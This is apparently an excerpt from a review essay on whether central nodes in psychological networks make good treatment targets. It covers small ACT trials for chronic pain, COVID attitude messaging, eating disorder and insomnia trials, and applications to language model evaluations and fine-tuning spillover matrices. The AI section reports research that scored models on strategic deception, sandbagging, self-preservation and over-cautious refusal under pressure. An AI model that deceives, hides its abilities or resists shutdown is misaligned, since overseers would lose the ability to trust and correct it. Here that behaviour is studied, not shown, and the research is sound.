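Lavefjord, Sundström and colleagues (2026) directly tested total effect centrality in *Examining the utility of process-focused data driven psychological networks*. They describe their study as the first to compare treating the most central node with treating the least central one in networks estimated from repeated ratings.

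Six people with chronic pain answered brief surveys five times a day. After a baseline of 14 to 20 days, the researchers estimated a continuous-time network for each person. Each network contained pain interference (how much difficulty the person had doing what they wanted to do) and three habits that acceptance and commitment therapy tries to change: lack of openness to unpleasant experiences, lack of awareness of the present, and lack of engagement with what matters to the person. Each participant then received about two weeks of online therapy for their most central habit and about two weeks for their least central one, in random order. Neither the participants nor the therapists knew which habit was the more central. Average pain interference, on a scale from 0 to 100, was as follows:

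| Participant | Treated first | Baseline | While treating the most central habit | While treating the least central habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most central | 55.4 | 55.2 | 52.1 |
| 2 | Most central | 18.5 | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Most central | 20.0 | 16.4 | 11.2 |
| 4 | Least central | 89.9 | 39.7 | 73.6 |
| 5 | Most central | 24.0 | 24.3 | 27.6 |
| 6 | Least central | 47.5 | 37.0 | 28.8 |

Interference was lower during treatment of the least central habit in four of the six participants. This alone isn't evidence against centrality, because participants 1 to 4 all did better in whichever phase came second, as one would expect if benefits build up or take time. Participants 5 and 6 did better in their first phase, one during treatment of the most central habit and the other during treatment of the least central. After also considering motivation and pain intensity, Lavefjord and colleagues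 judged that participants 2 and 3 had benefited more from treatment of the most central habit and participant 6 from treatment of the least central one. They concluded that the results did not support their hypothesis.

A study of six people with two-week phases could easily miss a moderate advantage, and the therapy exercises may have changed more than one habit at a time. The centrality values also changed considerably when the researchers reran the same estimation, although the order of the nodes mostly stayed the same.

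Lavefjord and colleagues then looked back at the three participants with the clearest results to see whether another way of choosing targets would have worked better. Strength and expected influence matched the more helpful phase in all three when computed from networks that linked symptoms at the same moment and split the habits into six narrower ones. But the researchers had tried more than two dozen alternatives on three people, so at least one was likely to match by chance. They present the result as a hypothesis for future studies.

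## Trials that target particular symptoms or beliefs

The chronic pain experiment made the right comparison but had only six participants. In a decisive trial, researchers would first estimate a network, then randomly assign several hundred patients to treatment of either a highly central symptom or a peripheral one, with the same number of sessions. If the centrality hypothesis is right, untreated symptoms will improve more in the patients treated for the central symptom. Random assignment would avoid the two main problems of the before-and-after studies, which are common causes and the drift of extreme scores towards the average.

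Such a trial has to be large. If treating the central symptom improved the other symptoms by 0.2 standard deviations more than treating the peripheral one, researchers would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No such trial with patients appears to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from a second small experiment on chronic pain, a large experiment on attitudes, and trials that treated one problem without comparing it with another target.

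### Networks drawn from patients' own judgements

Lavefjord, Sundström and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the network centrality hypothesis within process-based acceptance and commitment therapy*, also compared treating the most and least central habits, in random order, in six participants, but built the networks from the participants' own judgements about which of their problems affected which others. The links in such a network have a direction from the start, so its central nodes are the problems a patient believes to be causes.

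The results were more favourable. All six participants improved in line with the hypothesis on at least one of three outcomes (pain interference, motivation and pain intensity), but this is a lenient standard, and two of them also had one outcome that went against the hypothesis. The participants did not know which treatment was which, but they had supplied the causal judgements themselves, so someone who had just reported that avoidance causes most of her problems may expect more from a therapy that targets avoidance.

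If the result holds up in larger samples, it will support asking patients about causes, which is a different method from adding up correlations and may well lead to different targets. In the experiment with statistically estimated networks, Lavefjord and colleagues found that the skill participants later called most helpful seldom matched their most central node.

### Changing one attitude among many

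*Tailored interventions into broad attitude networks towards the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chambon, Dalege and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment to compare central and peripheral targets. The researchers estimated a network from 6,093 Dutch adults, with nodes such as trust in the authorities, worries and compliance with the rules. They then chose two central and two peripheral nodes that a short message could plausibly change.

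In the third of five survey waves, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read news headlines and invented study results meant to raise or lower either trust or the perceived social norm (whether most people follow the rules). A control group read about the growth of Netflix. In the fifth wave, they repeated the procedure for support for the measures and the pandemic's economic consequences. The analysis included 2,845 people in the third wave and 2,123 in the fifth. The effect sizes below are η², the share of the variation in answers that the assigned message accounts for.

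| Target of the message | Strength | Effect on the target | Other nodes that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1.83 | 0.02 | Support for the measures (0.01), social norm (0.01) |
| Social norm | 1.02 | 0.04 | None |
| Support for the measures | 2.05 | 0.01 | Social norm (0.01) |
| Economic consequences | 1.09 | Not significant | Worries about the measures (0.01), negative feelings (0.01) |

Only the first round seems to support targeting central nodes. In that round, the message about trust affected two other nodes, while the message about the social norm affected none, even though the norm message changed its own target more. In the second round, the message about the central node affected one other node and the message about the peripheral node affected two. With 27 nodes and a significance threshold of 0.01, chance alone would produce about one significant difference across the four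 comparisons, so the gap between one and two means little.

Trust and the social norm share an edge of 0.20. Raising trust raised the perceived norm, but changing the norm had no detectable effect on trust.

The social norm result is less reliable because Chambon and colleagues analysed only people who correctly answered a question about the message. In the group told that compliance was high, 55.5% passed, against 92.7% of those told it was low. The researchers suspect that news about falling compliance interfered. Because far more people were excluded from one group than the other, the two groups were no longer random samples of the same people. The trust comparison is safer because the pass rates were similar (69.5% and 72.3%).

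### Treatments chosen from a patient's network

Clinical researchers have mostly tested network-guided treatment as a package. In *Using individual networks to identify treatment targets for eating disorder treatment* (2021), Levinson, Hunt and colleagues surveyed 34 people with eating disorders five times a day for 15 days and used the answers to select treatment targets for each person. In *Personalizing Eating Disorder Treatment Using Idiographic Models* (2023), Levinson, Williams and colleagues gave 79 people ten sessions matched to their networks. Eating disorder severity fell, with a large effect size, and was still lower a year later.

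Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from the choice of targets. Ten sessions of competent therapy might have helped as much if the targets had been chosen another way. Fisher and colleagues' 2019 trial of personalised therapy for mood and anxiety disorders also had no comparison group. When Bringmann and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, no study had shown that network-based treatment was better than existing treatment.

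Randomised comparisons have since begun. The University of Louisville, where Levinson and colleagues work, ran a pilot with 80 people comparing network-informed therapy with enhanced cognitive behavioural therapy, the current standard for eating disorders. BiotechHunter's *Personalized Treatment for Eating Disorders Versus CBT-E Trial*, a copy of the registration, describes 14 sessions on each patient's top three targets. PlainTrial, another registry site, lists the pilot as completed, but no results appear to have been published. In a larger trial with 320 people, due to finish in February 2029, participants receive either modules for their most central symptoms or the same standard therapy, according to Tundra Space's *Innovations in Personalizing Treatment for Eating Disorders Using Idiographic Methods*.

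These trials can show whether the package works better than standard care, but not whether centrality is the reason, because the two treatments differ in more than their targets. To test this, a trial would need a third group that received modules for peripheral symptoms or for the most severe ones.

Choosing modules for each patient doesn't guarantee a better result. *A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs*, which covers internet-based treatments, found six studies that had personalised the content, only one of which reported better results than with standard content. In that study, anxious patients chose their own modules, but they also chose the frequency and form of their guidance, so the choice of modules may not explain the difference.

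The Dutch StayFine trial used networks to help prevent relapse in young people who had recovered from depression or anxiety. Participants in the treatment group received three fixed modules and three chosen partly on the basis of their baseline network. *Examining varying number of intervention-modules and change in individual networks* (Robberegt, Albers and colleagues, 2026) compared the networks of 69 people who had received modules on top of usual care with those of 68 who had received usual care alone. After correction for multiple testing, the two groups did not differ significantly in how their networks had changed, and completing more modules was not associated with more change.

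Before correction for multiple testing, network density and the centrality of fatigue both fell slightly as participants completed more modules. The researchers ran 45 such tests at the 5% level, which would produce about two false positives. These results can't show whether central nodes make better targets, because nobody received modules matched to peripheral nodes. They also don't show whether the programme prevented relapse.

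### Treating insomnia and measuring the rest

Trials of insomnia treatment provide the best evidence that treating one problem can improve others. Insomnia has effective therapies that researchers can deliver online to thousands of people. In the largest well-known trial, published in 2017, Freeman and colleagues randomly assigned 3,755 students at 26 British universities to online cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia or to usual care. After ten weeks, insomnia was 1.11 standard deviations lower in the therapy group than in the control group, paranoia was 0.19 lower, and hallucinations were 0.24 lower.

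Other trials have had similar results for more common complaints. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia (ICBT-i) Improves Comorbid Anxiety and Depression* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) pooled randomised trials and found that the therapy improved both anxiety and depression. *Insomnia as a mediating therapeutic target for depressive symptoms* (Henry, Miller and colleagues, 2020) used two large trials of a digital sleep treatment to study whether it reduces depressive symptoms by improving sleep.

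This is good evidence for the network theory's claim that symptoms affect one another, but much weaker evidence that central symptoms make better targets. None of these trials treated a second symptom for comparison, so insomnia may be an unusually good target or just one of many that would have worked.

Researchers use network intervention analysis to try to trace how such benefits spread. They add the treatment to the network as one more node, coded 1 for treated people and 0 for controls. According to *Maintaining Outcomes of Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, a symptom with an edge to the treatment node is directly affected, and a symptom connected only to directly affected symptoms may change indirectly.

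Blanken and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, using a trial of insomnia therapy for people who also had depression. They estimated networks for ten consecutive weeks, and the edges from the treatment ran mainly to sleep symptoms, such as waking too early. This is consistent with depressive symptoms improving because sleep improves. *Symptom-specific effects of cognitive therapy and behavior therapy for insomnia* (Blanken, Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 219 people assigned to cognitive therapy, behaviour therapy or a waiting list. Because the two therapies should work by different routes, this trial is closer to a comparison of two targets than a trial of a single therapy is.

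The analysis can still make a correlation look like an indirect effect. Suppose that unmeasured chronic stress worsens both insomnia and low mood, and that insomnia has no effect on mood. Treatment has a correlation of −0.50 with insomnia, and insomnia has a correlation of 0.36 with low mood. Treatment doesn't change mood, so its correlation with low mood is 0. The resulting network has an edge of −0.54 between treatment and insomnia and one of 0.42 between insomnia and low mood, which together make it look as if treatment improves mood by reducing insomnia.

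The network also has a false edge of 0.22 between treatment and low mood, which cancels the apparent benefit. In a small sample, the LASSO penalty could remove this weaker edge and leave only the misleading route. A researcher can guard against this mistake by first checking whether mood differs between the randomised groups, which it doesn't in this example.

### Treatments that change several symptoms at once

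Even when untreated symptoms improve, the change in the targeted symptom may not be the cause. The philosopher Markus Eronen calls an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once. Bringmann and colleagues, who include Eronen, give the example of benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for insomnia but which probably also reduce anxiety and worry directly. Psychological therapy for insomnia has a similar problem, because it often combines limits on time in bed with attempts to change how patients think.

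The problem is easy to express for Freeman and colleagues' trial. Let a be the therapy's effect on insomnia, c the effect of insomnia on paranoia, and b any effect of the therapy on paranoia that bypasses insomnia. The trial then measures

$$\text{total effect on paranoia}=b+a\,c$$

If b is zero, c is 0.19 divided by 1.11, or about 0.17, so lowering insomnia by one standard deviation lowers paranoia by 0.17. But learning to question anxious thoughts at night might also make someone less suspicious during the day. If this direct effect accounted for 0.10 of the 0.19, c would be only 0.08. Randomisation gives reliable values for a and the total effect, but the trial's results alone can't separate b from c.

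Therapists can try to make treatments narrower. In both chronic pain experiments, Lavefjord and colleagues split acceptance and commitment therapy into separate skills. The skills still overlapped, since in one exercise from the acceptance sessions people practiced noticing their sensations and emotions, which also trains awareness. The split had a drawback too, because some participants in the experiment with estimated networks complained that the treatment lacked coherence. The pandemic messages may also have been broad. Chambon and colleagues think that trust changed support for the measures, but they can't rule out that the message changed both trust and support directly.

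Frequent measurement helps if the target clearly changes before the other symptoms do. Bringmann and colleagues warn that this order can be hard to see when the other symptoms change soon afterwards. Researchers can also check by changing the same target in two different ways. If a drug and a change in sleeping habits improved sleep equally and mood equally, it would be less likely that each had affected mood separately from its effect on sleep.

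A trial also has to report how much each target changed, because a therapy that hardly moved the central symptom can't test its influence.

### Central symptoms may be harder to change

Centrality describes a symptom's connections, not how easily a therapist can change it. Lavefjord and colleagues suggest that a central process may be harder to change in some patients, or less accessible in therapy, and that their two-week phases may have been too short for wider effects to appear. Neighbouring symptoms may also keep a central symptom from changing, as they did with the hubs in van Elteren and colleagues' simulations.

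Even when the centrality hypothesis is true, a central symptom can be the worse treatment target because it may be harder to change. Suppose that lowering a central symptom by one standard deviation improves the other symptoms by a total of 1.0, and that lowering a peripheral symptom by the same amount improves them by 0.5. If ten sessions lower the central symptom by 0.3 standard deviations or the peripheral one by 0.8, treating the central symptom improves the others by 0.30 and treating the peripheral one improves them by 0.40. The peripheral symptom is the better target, and the patient also gets more relief from the treated symptom itself.

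In the pandemic experiment, the message about the social norm changed its target more than the message about trust changed its own. This is consistent with peripheral beliefs being easier to change, but a comparison of two messages with different wording can't show that this is generally true.

### What clinicians think of the advice

Clinicians seem to accept the network theory's description of mental disorders more readily than its advice on treatment. Schumacher and Kriston (2026), in *Mental Health Professionals’ Attitudes Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, surveyed 257 psychotherapists, physicians and clinical psychologists, mostly in Germany. On a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), agreement averaged 1.4 for statements that describe disorders as networks of interacting symptoms, but only 0.5 for statements that treatment should target individual symptoms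 and their interactions, and opinions varied widely.

The respondents agreed much more strongly, at 1.5, that treatment should target the underlying cause of a disorder. This partly conflicts with their support for the network description, although a clinician could reasonably believe that symptoms affect one another and share a cause. Respondents trained in cognitive behavioural therapy were more favourable to the network theory's treatment targets. In written comments, some said that considering links between symptoms was already normal practice, while others found the focus on symptoms superficial.

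Respondents said that in their own work they generally considered how symptoms interact (1.1), but they were close to neutral on whether they had used these interactions to plan treatment (0.1). Their doubts are weak evidence about centrality, because 71% had not heard of the network theory before the survey and the questions about targets also covered links between symptoms.

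## Correlations among behaviours across language models

A developer can score language models on dozens of behaviours within days, whereas a trial with several hundred patients takes years. The software psychologists use would turn these scores into a network and rank the behaviours by centrality. Each row of data in a clinical network study is usually a patient, but a researcher studying language models has to decide what a row represents, and that decision changes what every edge in the network means.

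### Models, checkpoints, prompts or personas

Researchers could compare different models or checkpoints (copies of one model saved at different points in its training). They could also compare a single model's answers under different prompts or personas (characters the model is prompted to play).

| Each row is | Question the correlations answer | What could shift many behaviours at once |
|---|---|---|
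| A different model | Are models that are more honest than others also less sycophantic? | Size, developer, quality of training |
| A checkpoint of one model | Which behaviours change together as training proceeds? | Amount of training so far |
| One model under a different prompt | Which behaviours change together when the instructions change? | Wording of the prompt |
| One model with a different persona | Which behaviours go together in the characters it plays? | Description of the character |

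These questions can have opposite answers. Suppose three models score 2, 3 and 4 on refusing dangerous requests, and each gets the same score on helping with harmless ones. Across models, the two behaviours correlate perfectly. Now suppose a strict prompt raises every model's refusal score by half a point and lowers its helpfulness score by half a point, while a lax prompt does the reverse. Within each model, the correlation is −1. Pooling all six combinations of model and prompt gives a correlation of 0.45.

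Comparing checkpoints seems to come closest to answering a developer's question, since checkpoints record what changed during training. But two behaviours that improve steadily over the same period will correlate strongly even if unrelated parts of the training data improved them. The correlations can also change during training, so a network estimated early may not describe the finished model. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' questionnaire answers before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Self-rated extraversion and neuroticism were both strongly associated with self-regulation after this training, but not reliably associated with it before.

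A bad night's sleep can make a patient irritable the next day, but a language model's answer on one test often can't affect its answer on another, because evaluators run each test in a fresh conversation where the model has no access to its other answers. In that case, any correlation that isn't due to chance must come from something the tests share, such as the model's parameters, the prompt or the judge that scores the answers.

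Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and then tested their behaviour, while varying the prompts and sampling settings. Stated intentions about sycophancy correlated 0.47 with behaviour when both were measured in the same conversation, but −0.07 when they were measured in separate ones. The stated intentions were fairly similar in both set-ups but the behaviour was not, so the models' earlier answers probably shaped their behaviour when both were in the same conversation.

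Training one disposition could still change another, because both depend on the same parameters. Spillover experiments can establish such a causal link, but test scores alone can't.

### The general alignment factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the most relevant data. It tested how 24 models from nine developers behaved under pressure, using 904 scenarios that covered 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, privacy protection and strategic deception. In many scenarios, the simulated user pressed harder if the model began to give way. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and on a sample of 50 scenarios its scores correlated 0.84 with those of human raters.

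Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive. Petrova and Burden ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. They call the first a general alignment factor, by analogy with general intelligence, and suggest that training on one property may transfer to others.

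When a single factor dominates, behaviours with higher loadings tend to have higher strength centrality. Strategic deception had the highest loading (0.963), so it would probably rank at or near the top in a well-estimated network of these behaviours. The factor could reflect transfer, where training one behaviour changes others, but Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may instead apply similar training to every behaviour. A company that works hard on honesty probably also works hard on resistance to manipulation, so the two would correlate across companies even if training one had no effect on the other.

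Differences in capability probably also contribute to these correlations. Across the 19 models compared, scores on the general factor correlated 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, holding capability constant would lower the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36.

The judge may also have inflated the correlations. If its scores favoured a certain style of answer, models with that style would score higher on everything. The judge and the human raters agreed well on scores, but they seldom identified the same specific failures (F1 = 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement).

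Loadings also depend on how hard the tests are. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, had the lowest positive loading, 0.232. Models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on the sandbagging test, so their scores hardly differed, whereas scores for strategic deception spanned more than 3.6 points. Noise must therefore account for more of the differences in sandbagging scores. A harder test could raise sandbagging's centrality without any change in the models.

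Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may need targeted training, because an agent has to persist with its goals to be useful but accept shutdown to be controllable. The loading is too small to support this. Self-preservation shares only about 1% of its variance with the general factor, and with 24 models a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to differ reliably from zero.

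The loading's negative sign is also puzzling. A score of 5 means exemplary behaviour, so a negative loading should mean that generally better-aligned models handle self-preservation slightly worse, but Petrova and Burden interpret it as less self-preserving behaviour in those models.

Refusals show a similar pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that refusals of many kinds of harmful request formed one dominant factor. It attributes this to a shared mechanism, citing research that traced refusal to a single direction in models' internal activity. If that is right, refusals on one topic don't cause refusals on others, however strongly they load on the factor.

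### 666 edges from 24 models

A principal component analysis needs only the correlations between behaviours. A partial correlation network also needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, and here that inverse does not exist. With S as the covariance matrix of the 37 behaviours across 24 models,

$$\text{possible edges}=\frac{37\times 36}{2}=666,\qquad \mathrm{rank}(S)\le 24-1=23$$

The rank is the number of independent ways in which the models differ. It is at most 23, because computing a covariance first subtracts the average, which uses up one of the 24. A 37-by-37 matrix has an inverse only if its rank is 37, so this one has none. The same problem arises in regression. If a researcher uses 24 models to predict one behaviour from the other 36, many different sets of weights will fit the scores perfectly, and the data don't determine which set is right.

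The LASSO penalty makes the calculation possible, but it suits a true network with few edges. A general factor instead produces a weak edge between every pair of behaviours. If all 37 behaviours correlated 0.54 with one another, every partial correlation would be only 0.027, because the other 35 behaviours would account for nearly everything any two had in common.

A researcher would need more than 10,000 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting an edge that weak. With only 24 models, the set of edges that survived the penalty would be largely random. The reanalysis of published symptom networks described earlier found that most edges became clear only above 70 observations per possible edge. Because 37 behaviours have 666 possible edges, reaching that level would take more than 46,620 models.

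Averaging the behaviours into Petrova and Burden's six categories would leave 15 possible edges and a matrix that can be inverted. There would still be only 1.6 models per possible edge, and a developer would learn only which broad category was central.

The 24 models are not independent cases either. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each made four of them, and Anthropic, Meta and Mistral each made three. Mistral's three models ranked lowest, and Anthropic's three were all in the top four. If differences between developers accounted for half of the variation in a behaviour, an average over the 24 models would be about as precise as an average over 11 independent ones.

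Grouping models by developer would not fully solve this. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that two Claude models had nearly identical questionnaire profiles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version differed widely. Models from different developers can also be alike. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on everyday dilemmas. Even where people were evenly split, on average at least 83% of ten models from different families recommended the same action.

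Shao and colleagues drew a correlation network of 20 questionnaire dimensions from nine models. Each model took the questionnaires five times in each of two languages, for 90 administrations in total, but the sample size is still nine because repeated tests of the same model don't add cases.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, handled this better by weighting repeated runs so that each model counted once. Contreras also repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models at a time. Four of the five factors were stable, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

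### The component behind questionnaire answers

Questionnaires are easier to run than 904 scenarios, so researchers have given them to more models. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores, and the second explained 12.0%. An empathy questionnaire correlated 0.946 with the first component, so it would probably rank high in centrality in a network of these scores. A developer might then conclude that empathy was the disposition to train.

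But the component seems to reflect how models answer questions about themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues had people rate 289 of the items on six properties. Items about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, tended to correlate positively with the component (standardised coefficient 0.23), while items describing socially desirable qualities tended to correlate negatively (−0.41).

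They also asked the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe feelings without claiming to have them. The models then disagreed less on many items. A score that gave those items the most weight correlated at 0.864 with the component.

This explanation is incomplete, since the six rated properties together accounted for only 22.1% of the variation in the items' correlations with the component. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect the component comes from the training that turns models into assistants, and suggest studying saved checkpoints to find out. Still, a model's empathy score may reflect its readiness to claim feelings more than how it would treat a distressed user.

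### Centrality computed from personas

*Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) applies the full clinical method to language models. It uses EBICglasso to estimate networks from ratings of how vividly respondents could imagine scenes and sensations, then computes the usual centrality indices. The human data came from Florida, Poland and London. Each of six open models simulated 600 respondents with different personas.

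The same items tended to be central across the human networks. The median correlation between these networks' expected influence values was 0.66 on one questionnaire and 0.76 on the other, although some of the human samples overlapped. The median correlations between model and human networks were 0.13 and 0.09. When the models rated each visual scene in a separate conversation, the items formed a single cluster in five of the six model networks, compared with four to six clusters in each human network.

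Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that the models lack memories organised by bodily experience, but the design allows a simpler explanation. Most prompts also described the persona's imagery ability, from no mental images at all to images almost as clear as sight. Between these extremes, average total scores ranged from 43 to 141 on a scale from 32 to 160. An instruction that raises or lowers every rating together is a common factor, and the researchers introduced this one themselves. They selected simulations to resemble the spread of human totals, but this did not remove the shared instruction.

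The centrality values also depended on how the correlations were estimated. Ranjan and Odegaard switched from polychoric to Spearman correlations because the polychoric ones gave unstable centralities, mainly for the language models.

### Self-descriptions and conduct

A network of questionnaire answers is useful for choosing what to train only if the answers predict behaviour. Contreras tested this with 300 new items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The 25 models described themselves very consistently, but when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, the ratings correlated only 0.09 on average with the self-descriptions. The human ratings correlated 0.51 with those of AI judges, so they were not just noise.

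For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation with self-description was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but even that was not reliably above zero.

Other studies found similar gaps between how models rate themselves and how they behave. All 25 models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas that divided people. Han and colleagues found that only about 24% of the links between self-rated traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% pointed in the direction that research on humans would predict, which is close to chance. Telling a model to play an agreeable character greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

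Narrower questions can predict behaviour better. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, attitudes about honesty correlated 0.67 with behaviour in the same conversation and 0.53 in separate ones. But only two of the 11 models kept a positive average correlation across all the tasks when the conversations were separate. Before using a questionnaire in a network, researchers would have to check how well it predicts each behaviour in each model.

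### What a ranking would mostly measure

Ranking Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours by strength would mostly measure how closely each test tracks the general factor, and the ranking would be very noisy because it covers only 24 models. It could still help evaluators choose a few tests to stand in for the full set, as Petrova and Burden propose. A ranking based on questionnaires would mostly measure shared habits in how models describe themselves. Neither ranking gives a developer good grounds for choosing what to train.

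Better data could change this judgement. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of one model on different random mixtures of examples, then score their behaviour in separate conversations. The copies would all have the same size and developer, so differences in training would cause most of the remaining correlations. But the researchers would know what each copy was trained on, so they could estimate the effect of each kind of training directly, without a centrality index.

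Centrality would be more useful if a ranking computed from existing models predicted the results of spillover experiments. The ranking could do so even if the general factor is a common cause of the behaviours. Suppressing a cough doesn't treat the tumour that causes it, but fine-tuning on one behaviour changes parameters that other behaviours also use, so it might shift the general factor itself. If training on the behaviours with the highest loadings shifted the factor most, central behaviours would be good targets even though none of them causes the others.

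## Training one disposition and measuring the others

A developer can test whether training a model to be honest also makes it less sycophantic by fine-tuning it on honesty and measuring both dispositions before and after. Repeating this for every disposition fills a table called the spillover matrix, with a row for each disposition trained and a column for each one measured. The diagonal cells show how well the training worked on its target, and the other cells show spillovers, which are its effects on the other dispositions. Each spillover has a direction, unlike an edge in a symptom network, because training honesty and measuring sycophancy is a different experiment from training sycophancy and measuring honesty.

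### 49 values, trained one at a time

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) appears to contain the largest spillover matrices so far. The 66 values it uses come from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and most are dispositions in the sense used here, such as resisting pressure to agree with a crowd, avoiding a preachy tone, or pointing out bugs the user did not ask about.

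They trained four base models, a small and a large one from each of the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, on one value at a time, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the models to imitate example answers, with 5,000 examples per value. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained them to favour whichever of two answers fit the value better, with 4,000 pairs per value. Public preference data had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values, so the matrices they compare have 49 rows and 66 columns.

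Another language model wrote 11,188 scenarios to test the trained models. In each scenario, two values call for different actions. For example, a gardener who has read conflicting advice about pruning roses demands a plain yes or no, so giving a clear answer conflicts with admitting uncertainty. A judge model rated how closely each response followed a given value. The average rating, from 0 to 1, is the trained model's adherence to that value.

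If adherence to a value is a before training and a′ after it, the score in the matrix is

$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

A positive score is the share of the remaining gap to full adherence that training closed, and a negative score is the share of existing adherence that it removed. Suppose a model's adherence to a value starts at 0.60. If training on another value raises it to 0.70, that closes 0.10 of the 0.40 gap, for a score of 0.25. If adherence instead falls to 0.45, the model has lost 0.15 of its original 0.60, for a score of −0.25.

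Training usually worked, with average scores on the target value between 0.26 and 0.42 across the eight combinations of model and method. It also changed many untrained values. In the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, the average score on the target was 0.33, and the average size of the change in an untrained value was 0.18. Noise inflates the second figure because positive and negative errors don't cancel when their sizes are averaged. But each value appeared in about 340 scenarios, so noise probably explains only a small part of it. The worst single spillover was −0.79, meaning that training on one value removed most of the model's adherence to another.

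The pattern of spillovers depended more on how a model was trained than on which model it was. When two models had the same kind of training, their spillover matrices correlated between 0.87 and 0.94. When one had SFT and the other DPO, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.69, even for the same base model. The two methods used different examples, so the lower correlations could come from the data as much as from the method. A developer could probably learn a lot about a large model by running the experiments on a small one, but only with the training data and method intended for the large one.

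### How widely one disposition affects the rest

The quantity to compare with centrality is a disposition's out-influence, the average of its row without the diagonal cell. With m dispositions measured,

$$O_i=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}$$

Averaging the absolute values of the cells instead gives the typical size of the spillovers, whatever their direction. The two averages can rank dispositions differently, as in this invented matrix:

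| Disposition trained | Honesty | Resisting flattery | Warmth | Out-influence | Average size of spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Resisting flattery | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Warmth | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

Training a model to resist flattery has the largest spillovers, but the positive and negative ones cancel out. Training honesty is the better choice for a developer who wants all three dispositions to improve. Strength centrality doesn't show whether a node's spillovers would help or cancel out, because it adds up edge weights regardless of sign.

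In Liu and colleagues' tests, the signed average is also a poor measure of whether training on one value improves the others overall, because each scenario makes the model choose between two values. If the judge's ratings of the two sides mirror each other, one value gains whatever the other loses. If every value also appears in equally many scenarios, average adherence across the 66 values must be 0.5 both before and after training. In the smaller Qwen model, DPO raised adherence to the target by 0.17 on average, so the other 65 values would have to lose 0.17 in total, or about 0.003 each, whichever value was the target. The scoring formula loosens this constraint somewhat, but the average size of the spillovers is still more informative here than the signed average. To measure overall improvement, a developer needs a separate test for each disposition, as in Petrova and Burden's scenarios,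 so that a model can improve on all of them.

Liu and colleagues published their matrices as heatmaps and did not rank the 49 values by either kind of row average, so they do not report which value has the widest effects. They have released their code and data, which should make the calculation fairly easy. It would first need to subtract the average of each column, because some values may shift after almost any training. The SFT models also started as base models that had not learned to follow instructions, so part of every row may reflect a model learning to act as an assistant rather than the effect of the trained value.

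### Predicting spillover from similarity

Filling a spillover matrix requires training on each value, which takes a lot of compute. To test whether they could predict the cells without that training, Liu and colleagues correlated the similarity of each pair of values with the spillover between them.

The obvious measure compares the written descriptions of two values, using software that turns sentences into lists of numbers. It was nearly useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best measures used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One of them used a "persona vector" for each value, which is the difference between the model's average activations for answers that follow the value and for answers that oppose it. The more closely two values' vectors pointed in the same direction, the more training on one tended to raise the other. The best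 activation-based measure reached a correlation of 0.45.

No similarity measure could have scored much above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on A may change B more than training on B changes A. Liu and colleagues found this ceiling by correlating each matrix with a version of itself in which both directions had been averaged. This procedure would give about 0.71 even if the two directions were unrelated, so 0.89 suggests a correlation of roughly 0.6 between them. This is somewhat encouraging for centrality, because an undirected edge loses less information when influence is about equally strong both ways, as in the balanced loops between symptoms described earlier. But with a correlation of 0.6, influence could still be much stronger in one direction for many pairs.

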